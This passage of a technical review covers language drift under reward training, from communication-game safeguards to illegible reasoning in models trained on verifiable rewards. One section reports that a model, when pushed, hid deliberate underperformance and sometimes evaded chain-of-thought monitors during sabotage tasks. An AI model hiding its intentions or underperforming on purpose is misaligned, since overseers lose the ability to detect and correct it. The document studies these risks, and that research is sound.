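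*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen threshold. It also notes that PPO already limits the size of each step. But many small steps can still add up to a large distance from the base model.

Noukhovitch and colleagues cite the computation the penalty requires and earlier claims that it only slows training. In their own tests, which trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, a larger penalty weight $\beta$ did slow training, but it also improved the trade-off between reward and drift. A developer who compares two penalties after the same number of steps may therefore mistake slower learning for better protection, or overlook a real benefit.

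### Seeded iterated learning

Instead of charging for drift, a developer can let a copy of the model drift and then keep only part of what it learned. Lu and colleagues adapted this idea from research on how languages evolve, in which each generation learns from a limited number of examples produced by the one before. Patterns that are easy to generalize survive, and irregular ones tend to disappear. Their version starts from a pretrained model, hence "seeded", and repeats these steps:

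1. Copy the current speaker and listener, the students, to make two teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward.
3. Have the teacher speaker write its most likely message for each training input, and train the student speaker to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the student listener on the task while the new student speaker stays fixed.
5. Start again with the updated students.

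Suppose the teacher gives "child" a 70% probability and "punk" 30% in the same context. If it always writes its most likely word, the student trains only on "child", and the drift disappears from the data. If "punk" had reached 60%, the student would train only on "punk". This may partly explain why the length of the reward phase mattered in the toy game of objects and properties. The method worked best with a phase of medium length, because the teachers learned too little in a short phase, and after a long one they had already drifted before the students trained on their output.

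The team also tested whether imperfect imitation helps. Even very long imitation did no harm when the students learned from the teacher's most likely messages, but it made their language worse when they copied the teacher's full probability distribution. This fits the idea that the method works by passing on only part of what the teacher learned.

In the translation game, the method raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and kept the English at its pretrained level. Ordinary joint training raised German BLEU by 11.3 points, but its English score collapsed. The method's English messages also became more fluent, as their negative log-probability improved by 11%, and an image model matched them to pictures about as well as before. Rare words still caused drift.

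The method protected the English only while it was in use. Whether the team switched to ordinary joint training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. So the method hadn't led the pair to a stable solution in English.

Lu and colleagues compared seeded iterated learning with multi-task training, which adds a loss on human translations to the task loss. With a weight of 0.1 on the human data, multi-task training nearly matched the German score of seeded iterated learning, but its English drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift but lowered the German score by 0.9 and 3.6 BLEU points.

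Multi-task training later proved less stable than this comparison suggests. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the English score of a model trained this way collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human data more weight only delayed the collapse. At the same point, the gradients of the two losses began to point in opposite directions, perhaps because the human data came from talks and the game used image captions. The team doesn't claim to know exactly how this conflict would cause drift.

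Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its speakers gave human translations a lower probability than multi-task speakers did. The supervised variant combines the two methods by adding the loss on human translations to the teachers' training, while the students still only imitate the teachers. It had the highest English BLEU of the methods compared and a German score similar to those of the other two. It gave human translations a higher probability than plain seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than multi-task training did.

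These results have been hard to repeat. In the 2023 version of the game, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that seeded iterated learning did worse than plain REINFORCE on both languages, even after extensive tuning. They used transformers and REINFORCE, while the original work used recurrent networks and let the listener's gradient flow back to the speaker.

The procedure could also be used with an adapter, by copying and training only the adapter in each round. The original experiments used small networks with no frozen part, so they don't show how well this would work. Morris and colleagues found that very small updates restricted learning by imitation much more than learning from a reward, so an adapter might filter out more of the teacher's oddities, or it might keep the student from learning the task.

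### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset, which replaces the imitation phase with a direct change to the weights. Alongside the model's weights $\theta$, the method keeps a moving average $\bar\theta$, which starts at the base model's weights $\theta_0$. After every training step,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta$$

where $\eta$ is slightly below 1. At long intervals, the method sets the model to the average and then sets the average back to the base model:

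$$\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta, \qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow \theta_0$$

With PPO, the network that predicts rewards keeps its weights through the reset, which helps the model relearn the task quickly.

In the translation game, the team trained for 50,000 steps and reset every 23,000. These are the final scores, averaged over five runs:

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Listener only, speaker fixed | 30.8 | 36.3 |
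| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE, seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| REINFORCE, human translations added | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| REINFORCE, KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE, Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset preserved the full English score and most of the improvement in German. The final measurement slightly overstates its benefit because the last reset came only 4,000 steps earlier. After the first reset, however, the English score stayed above its previous low even once the German score had recovered.

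The KL penalty did surprisingly little here, recovering only 1.2 of the 6.7 English points that plain REINFORCE lost relative to the fixed speaker. But the penalty was measured against a separate model of English text rather than the base speaker. It can discourage bad grammar, but it doesn't measure whether the English matches the French. The team also searched only briefly for the best settings.

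It isn't entirely clear why the resets work. In this game $\eta$ was 0.99, so the base model's share of the average should fall below 1/20,000 within 1,000 steps. By step 23,000, the average would consist almost entirely of recent, drifted versions of the model. Either averaging those versions removes much of the drift, or the code updates the average less often than the description implies.

On the film reviews, Elastic Reset finished with a sentiment score of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.32 on human reviews, compared with 0.596 and 33.45 for PPO with a KL penalty. Both differences are within the error margins. The results over the whole course of training are better evidence for Elastic Reset, which drifted less at each level of reward. Even without a KL penalty, it roughly matched the best PPO run that used one.

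The team's largest experiment tested Elastic Reset with an adapter. They trained LLaMA-7B with LoRA to answer technical questions, using a reward model based on votes from a question-and-answer site. Both versions had the same KL penalty:

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity of human answers | Programming problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
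| PPO, LoRA and KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| The same with Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

A model trained with an adapter and a KL penalty still lost more than a quarter of its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The loss is about five problems, so it may partly be chance, and it indicates forgetting rather than less natural language. The experiment also had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison. Still, the result gives direct reason not to assume that these two safeguards are enough together.

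With LoRA, Elastic Reset needs little extra memory, because the moving average has to cover only the adapter. Resetting that average to the base model only requires restoring the adapter's starting values.

### Training on several tasks

Changing the task can also make a private code less useful. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas proved this for a very small game in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the message.

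Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the message says. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = \theta_I - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the two probabilities add up to less than one, the executor learns to always do the opposite of what it is told. For example, suppose the executor initially interprets English messages correctly with probability 0.6, but the instructor sends the right message with probability only 0.3. The executor's gradient is then −0.2 and the instructor's is 0.1, so the executor learns to reverse the messages before the instructor learns to send the right ones.

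The two-task version adds a task with the opposite rule for which button goes with which shape. The second task has its own instructor, which starts out identical to the first, but both tasks use the same executor. The executor's gradient is then the difference between the two instructors' probabilities, which is zero at the start. As each instructor adapts to what the executor already does, the two probabilities move in opposite directions, and the resulting gradient strengthens the executor's original understanding. An executor that starts above 0.5 therefore never drifts. The proof covers only agents with a single parameter each and instructors that start out identical.

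The strategy game is a more realistic test. Its instructor can only choose among 500 common instructions written by people, so the grammar cannot get worse, but the executor can still change how it responds to them. "Swordman" drifted more than other words, probably because spearmen were slightly stronger in this game, and an executor that mistakenly built them when asked for swordmen won more often.

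To measure drift, Jacob and colleagues paired each executor with instructors it hadn't trained with. The executors had trained either on the original rules alone or on those rules and two variants. The table gives the percentage of games won:

| Unfamiliar instructor | One version | One version, three times the training | Three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
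| Trained on variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because those executors played the same total number of games. Training on three versions helped by 1.5 to 4.2 points. On the original rules with their own instructors, the single-task executor won 86.9% of its games and the multi-task executor won 76.5%. The single-task executor was therefore much better with its own partner but slightly worse with an instructor that used words as people do. Its partner had also learned better tactics, which explains part of the difference, but the reversal is good evidence that training on several versions reduced drift.

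This method could be combined with an adapter because it changes only what earns a reward. However, it requires tasks that need the same words for different purposes, and minor variations of one task may not be enough.

### A multilingual model in an image game

Most of these methods were developed on small networks. *Emergent Communication Fine-Tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proposed communication games as a further training stage for large pretrained models. The same group tested the idea on mBART, a model pretrained on text in 25 languages, in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (Downey, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). They aimed to improve translation without learning from any human translations.

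In one version of the game, the speaker receives an English caption and writes a message in English or in the other language of the pair. In another, it receives only the image. In both, the listener must pick the right image out of 16. The gradient flows back through the words, as in seeded iterated learning.

Downey and colleagues used two main safeguards against drift. A KL term penalised the speaker for departing from a frozen language model, made by further training mBART's decoder on ordinary text. A mask limited each message to the tokens that make up 99% of ordinary text in the chosen language. They also prevented the speaker from repeating any run of four tokens.

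They didn't freeze any part of mBART. The speaker, the listener and the small new layers that connected them to the images all trained together, so this was full fine-tuning with limits on the output. After the game, the model trained on translations that it had generated itself, a method known as back-translation. The baseline model trained only in this way. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over both directions, from the best of three runs:

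| English paired with | Back-translation only | With the caption game | With the image-only game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 | 15.58 | 15.30 |
| German | 22.39 | 22.42 | 21.93 |
| Nepali | 3.60 | 4.14 | 3.43 |
| Sinhala | 2.95 | 3.02 | 0.04 |

Reporting the best run hides how unstable the training was. Of the 12 runs with the caption game, 4 ended with a BLEU score near zero, including 2 of the 3 for Nepali, the language with the largest gain. All 3 Sinhala runs with the image-only game failed too, while none of the baseline runs did.

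The failed runs may have drifted too far for back-translation to repair, but the team didn't measure the quality of the messages during the game. Their follow-up experiments changed the image encoder, the order of the training stages, and whether the game alternated with back-translation, but none removed the KL term or the mask, or froze part of the model. The successful runs therefore show that a fully trainable pretrained model can go through such a game and still translate well. They don't show whether the safeguards were responsible, or whether training only an adapter would have prevented the failures.

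## Drift in the reasoning text of models trained on verifiable rewards

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. When a developer trains it on a verifiable reward, a program checks only the final answer, so the reward doesn't constrain the wording of the chain of thought, as in the communication games. During training, the model itself is the only reader of this text, which it uses to work out what to write next. Every update can therefore change both how the model writes and how it reads, much as joint training changed both the speaker and the listener in those games.

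Pretraining works against drift in reasoning text, because a pretrained model already processes ordinary language well. How far the text drifts therefore has to be measured. Drift matters for safety as well as convenience, because developers read the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing and why.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The company rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 steps of GRPO, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

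R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's movement between replacements but did not hold it near its starting point. This makes R1-Zero weak evidence about what a penalty tied to the original base model would have done.

Language mixing is at most a mild form of drift. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too. Someone who knows both languages could follow the text as long as the words keep their usual meanings. Other changes in R1-Zero's style were harmless to readers. For example, the word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common after about step 8,000, as the model checked its work more often.

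For the later model, R1, the team began with thousands of readable examples and added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

To measure how this reward affects performance, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it. Language consistency fell steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. This suggests that the reward reduces performance only slightly, at least for a model that had already learned from readable examples. But the reward only counts words in the right language, so a meaningless string of English words would get full marks for English. The experiment therefore doesn't show how keeping the reasoning clear would affect performance.

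*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports that as models improved under verifiable rewards, their reasoning moved towards the language that dominated pretraining. Harder tasks and more random sampling strengthened the effect, which also appeared outside mathematics. Rewarding the intended language reduced the switching, but some trade-off with performance remained. The resulting text may be fluent, so these results are better evidence of which language a model reasons in than of whether it reasons in natural language.

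### The dispute over illegible reasoning

Jose (2025) made a stronger claim in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing those passages lowers accuracy considerably. If so, text that means nothing to people might still help the model.

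Part of the evidence has since weakened. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of R1 with a different company hosting the model. The test gives R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scores the reasoning for illegibility, so a higher score means less legible text.

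| | Original host, Targon | New host, Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both hosts nominally ran the same model and apparently stored its weights at the same reduced precision. The difference was largest where the original reasoning was least legible. On questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Most likely, Targon was running R1 badly, and much of the gibberish came from the hosting rather than from reward training.

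Jose replied that the argument was convincing and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He mentioned feedback that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to text that was merely hard to follow. He still found the removal result interesting, and he suspected that his results for Qwen models depend less on the host. He added that illegible reasoning could help a model somewhat even if legible reasoning would help it more.

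*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a report from the research programme SPAR, notes that the removal test can also mislead, because deleting part of a chain of thought leaves the model with text unlike anything it would normally continue. Accuracy might fall for that reason alone, even if the deleted part contained nothing useful. The report suggests that a better test would be to train one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on traces with the gibberish deleted, then compare their performance.

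In another experiment, Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. Many individual questions did show a correlation, but it was positive for some and negative for others, so these largely cancelled out. This doesn't fit the idea that illegible text is usually essential, or the idea that it always does harm.

### Readable and monitorable reasoning in 2026

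Examples of strange text from newer models are easy to find. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an unintelligible fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They also mention tools that translate the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. In one example, the jargon "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge." Neither example shows how often such text appears.

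Developers' reports don't necessarily settle this, because a monitor needs more than readable text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability (how well someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour) has decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

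OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. The company saw no evidence of messages concealed inside ordinary-looking text. Hiding intentions doesn't require language drift, because a model can leave them out and still write perfect English. The overview is therefore evidence that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but not that it is harder to read.

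Reasoning can also become harder to follow because less of it is written down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass internal vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Penalties on wording would not help here, because they apply only to text.

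### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller ask whether reward training can cause drift in principle and what would have to be given up to prevent it. Their October 2026 preprint treats a model $\pi$ as a distribution over pairs of a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$, given a prompt $x$. The model's language drift, $\mathrm{LD}(\pi)$, is the divergence from human writing defined earlier, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{(HL)} \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over prompts. They assume that texts have limited length and that both people and models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

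They define reward training as any sequence of models whose expected reward never decreases, and supervised fine-tuning as any sequence whose average loss on the training distribution never increases. These definitions leave out how gradient descent gets from one model to the next.

**Theorem 1.** Reward training permits unlimited drift:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{(RL)}) = \infty$$

The supremum covers every sequence that starts from the given base model. To prove the theorem, they take a model $\pi^*$ that always answers correctly but always writes the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write. They then mix it with the base model $\pi_0$:

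$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\pi_0 + \frac{n}{n+1}\pi^*$$

As $n$ grows, the reward never falls below the base model's, while the probability of every other chain of thought approaches zero and the drift approaches infinity.

**Theorem 2.** Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit $\gamma$, which depends on the base model and the training data:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{(SFT)}) \le \gamma < \infty$$

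A model whose loss never rises must keep assigning probability to the texts in its training distribution. How far it can drift from human writing therefore depends on how closely its training data resembles human writing.

**Theorem 3.** Any limit on drift also limits reward. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be the set of models with drift no greater than $\epsilon$, and $\mathcal{R}$ the expected reward. For every $\epsilon \ge 0$ there is some $\delta > \epsilon$ such that

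$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\delta)} \mathcal{R}(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\epsilon)} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

The model with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer. It therefore gives zero probability to wrong answers that people sometimes write, which makes its drift infinite. For any drift limit, mixing a little of this model into the highest-reward model within the limit raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed the limit.

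Sullivan and Koller conclude from this that developers must accept increasing drift to keep improving the most capable models with verifiable rewards, and that this drift may make the reasoning harder to monitor.

### What their measure counts as drift

The proofs look sound, but their relevance to readable text depends on a measure that also counts some entirely natural output as drift. Suppose that people use two phrasings equally often, and a model uses one of them 99.9% of the time. Its drift is

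$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 2.76 \text{ nats}$$

although a person could have written everything it produces. If the model drops the second phrasing altogether, the drift is infinite.

Theorem 1 is also affected. Its proof uses the chain of thought people are least likely to write, but it works equally well with the most likely one. A model that always gives the most common human explanation, followed by the correct answer, also has infinite drift. The drift in the proof grows slowly, because the mixture gives every text at least $1/(n+1)$ of its probability under the base model, and so adds at most $\ln(n+1)$ to the base model's drift. To add 10 nats, the mixture must sample from the base model at most once in 22,000 attempts.

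The limit in Theorem 2 can also be too loose to be useful. It is at least as large as the difference between $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$, the largest and smallest ratios between a text's probability in human writing and in the training distribution. If one text is a million times as likely in human writing as in the training distribution, the limit is about a million nats or more. By comparison, a model that picked 256 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a drift below 3,000 nats. A supervised model avoids writing random tokens because of its training loss, which is much more restrictive than the limit derived from it.

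The importance of Theorem 3 depends on how much a given limit on drift lowers the reward. Suppose that 90% of people solve a problem correctly, and a model writes the same solutions they do, but with only 0.1% of them wrong instead of 10%. Its drift is only 0.37 nats, and each further tenfold reduction in errors adds 0.23 nats. The drift approaches infinity as the errors disappear, but a modest limit would barely lower accuracy. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't know how steep this trade-off is in practice.

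They also grant that the divergence in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers, with the reasoning text unchanged, but argue that this is still language drift. On a problem people usually get wrong, most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A model that kept this reasoning but gave right answers would be writing wrong arguments followed by correct conclusions, so the arguments would no longer mean what they used to.

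This reply works for a model that keeps the whole range of human reasoning, but a model could write what the successful minority writes. If one person in ten solves the problem, a model that gives their solutions 99.9% of the time has a drift of 5.9 nats, even though nearly all its reasoning is correct, natural and consistent with its answers. A problem nobody has solved requires new reasoning, but that reasoning can still be in ordinary language, as it is in most mathematical papers.

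Theorem 3 doesn't hold if the divergence is measured in the other direction, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P^{(HL)})$. Drift is then large when the model writes things that people rarely write, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term. A model that reproduced only the successful human solutions would earn the full reward with a drift of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of people who succeed. That is 2.3 nats if one in ten succeeds and 20.7 nats if one in a billion does, for a whole solution that might be thousands of tokens long. Limiting drift to that level would therefore not reduce the reward. This is the same reasoning as in the theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues, with people in place of the base model.

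Under the reversed measure, drift in Theorem 1 would no longer be infinite either, because people give every text some probability. But it could be as large as for any text, so rewarding only the answer still doesn't rule out nonsense in the reasoning. The theorems don't establish that strong performance requires such nonsense.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Theorem 1 concerns what reward training permits. To explain when drift happens, Sullivan and Koller propose that it is a side effect of learning something new. If the base model can already solve a task, training only has to make its existing good answers more common, which they call behaviour sharpening. If it can't, the model has to discover new behaviour, and may pick up new ways of writing in the process.

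They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that Morris and colleagues also used. They trained small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and separately with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. They don't specify in the methods section or the training appendix whether they trained all parameters or used LoRA, so the experiments can't be classed as either.

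Legibility was measured by how often three small chat models could guess a model's answer from part of its chain of thought, without seeing the question. Each chain was cut at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. A guess counted as a success if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the chain, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, called self-legibility, the guesses came from the other four runs of the same model and training method.

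The legibility rows below give the area between the two methods' curves. Negative numbers mean the reward-trained models were less legible than the supervised ones. "Matched" means the compared checkpoints had similar accuracy.

| | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base accuracy, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
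| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Self-legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Self-legibility difference, matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

There are two base accuracies because the untrained models went on to invent and answer further questions after the first, while the reward depended only on the last answer. The first row counts correct first answers in those cases, so the two rows don't overlap and can be added. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had to learn much more.

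The results fit the hypothesis. Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less legible than supervised training did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Further checks indicated that the models were using their reasoning. For example, replacing a model's chain of thought with one written for another question made its original answer much less likely.

The evidence is limited. The task was the same throughout, so only the models' familiarity with it varied, and Qwen also differs from the other two in size and pretraining. The gaps also appear small. Readers can hardly guess the answer early in a trace, so an area of 0.56 makes sense only if the areas are summed over the ten cuts. An area of −0.24 would then be an average difference of about 2 percentage points, though the difference is probably larger near the end.

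The base models have no legibility score either. Supervised training taught the other group to write like GSM8K's human solutions, a style that was probably common in the chat models' training data. Some of the gap may therefore come from supervised training making the text easier to follow, rather than reward training making it harder.

The sample texts suggest mild drift. In a problem about a groomer who charges $100, the reward-trained Llama writes "The total cost of the dog is $100" before giving the correct price after a discount. Elsewhere it writes 2 − 25 = 23 instead of 25 − 2 = 23. The sentences are repetitive and sometimes wrong, but recognisable as English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they saw nothing like the illegible fragment from GPT-5, and they plan to add more datasets and an experimental test of Theorem 3.

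They interpret the lower self-legibility of Llama and Gemma as a sign that separate runs drift in different directions. If every run had developed the same private code, the runs should have been able to read one another well. This matters for monitoring, because a model trained on the same task might not be able to follow a drifted model's reasoning. But the inference is indirect, since text that is confusing in the same way in every run could also score badly. The self-legibility gaps for the best checkpoints are also smaller than the gaps with outside readers, so some of the drift may be shared.

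### What follows for models with few trained parameters

Training only a small part of the model restricts which distributions it can reach, so an adapter may be unable to produce the mixture in the proof of Theorem 1. But drift can still be unlimited with a single trainable parameter. Suppose that people and the base model both write "the" with probability 0.3 at some position, and training can only subtract a number from its logit. Subtracting 5 produces a drift of 1.1 nats at that position, subtracting 10 produces 2.6, and each further unit adds about 0.3 without limit. If the model can solve its problems without using the word, the reward never falls. The text would also remain readable, so the example shows that a small parameter count doesn't guarantee low drift, and that high drift by this measure doesn't always mean unreadable text.

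Only a limit on the size of the change can guarantee a limit on drift. The earlier limit on how far token probabilities can move also applies to drift. If no logit changes by more than 0.1, the drift over 256-token texts can rise by at most about 51 nats.

Theorem 3 gives no reason to prefer an adapter either. For any limit on drift, the best reward an adapter can reach is no higher than the best among all models. An adapter might reach its highest possible reward at some finite drift. The theorem's strict trade-off could then fail for it, but only because it couldn't improve any further. The theorem compares only the best possible models, so it doesn't cover the drift from noisy updates that an adapter might avoid.

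There is some direct evidence that LoRA doesn't prevent illegible reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a SPAR project, trained rank-32 adapters with GRPO on two Qwen models that had already learned to imitate R1. The researchers looked for settings that would produce strange text, and the most effective was a high sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common in the answers the model generates during training.

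Several runs on GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied output, produced more and more nonsense tokens while accuracy rose or stayed the same. In one trace, the model correctly subtracted a $240 trade-in from the price of a phone, but its sentences contained fragments of code and characters from several other writing systems. Runs at a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, produced little or no nonsense. In a longer run on about 64,000 harder problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model started producing nonsense even without the bonus. It continued to do so when sampled at an ordinary temperature of 1, because the adapter had by then learned to produce it.

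A likely explanation is that random sampling inserted odd tokens into correct answers, and the reward then reinforced everything in those answers. The model learned to work around the nonsense. In nearly every example, the steps needed to reach the answer were still in plain language, so the researchers don't believe the model had developed a code. They also tried to force one by rewarding very short answers, but the models tended to stop reasoning usefully before they invented a compressed language.

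The project also reversed the KL penalty, so that the model was rewarded for diverging from its starting point. Models often solved the problem legibly and then added hundreds of repeated symbols, so a high KL divergence can come from junk at the end of the text even when the reasoning is easy to follow. At a temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully legible despite the same incentive.

Some of the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs with different seeds. This contrasts with the finding that separate runs drift in their own directions, but the drift was also of a different kind. Sullivan and Koller's models wrote clumsy arithmetic prose, while these models inserted tokens unrelated to the problem. The SPAR researchers used LoRA to save computing power and didn't run the same experiments with full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the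 adapter reduced the nonsense.
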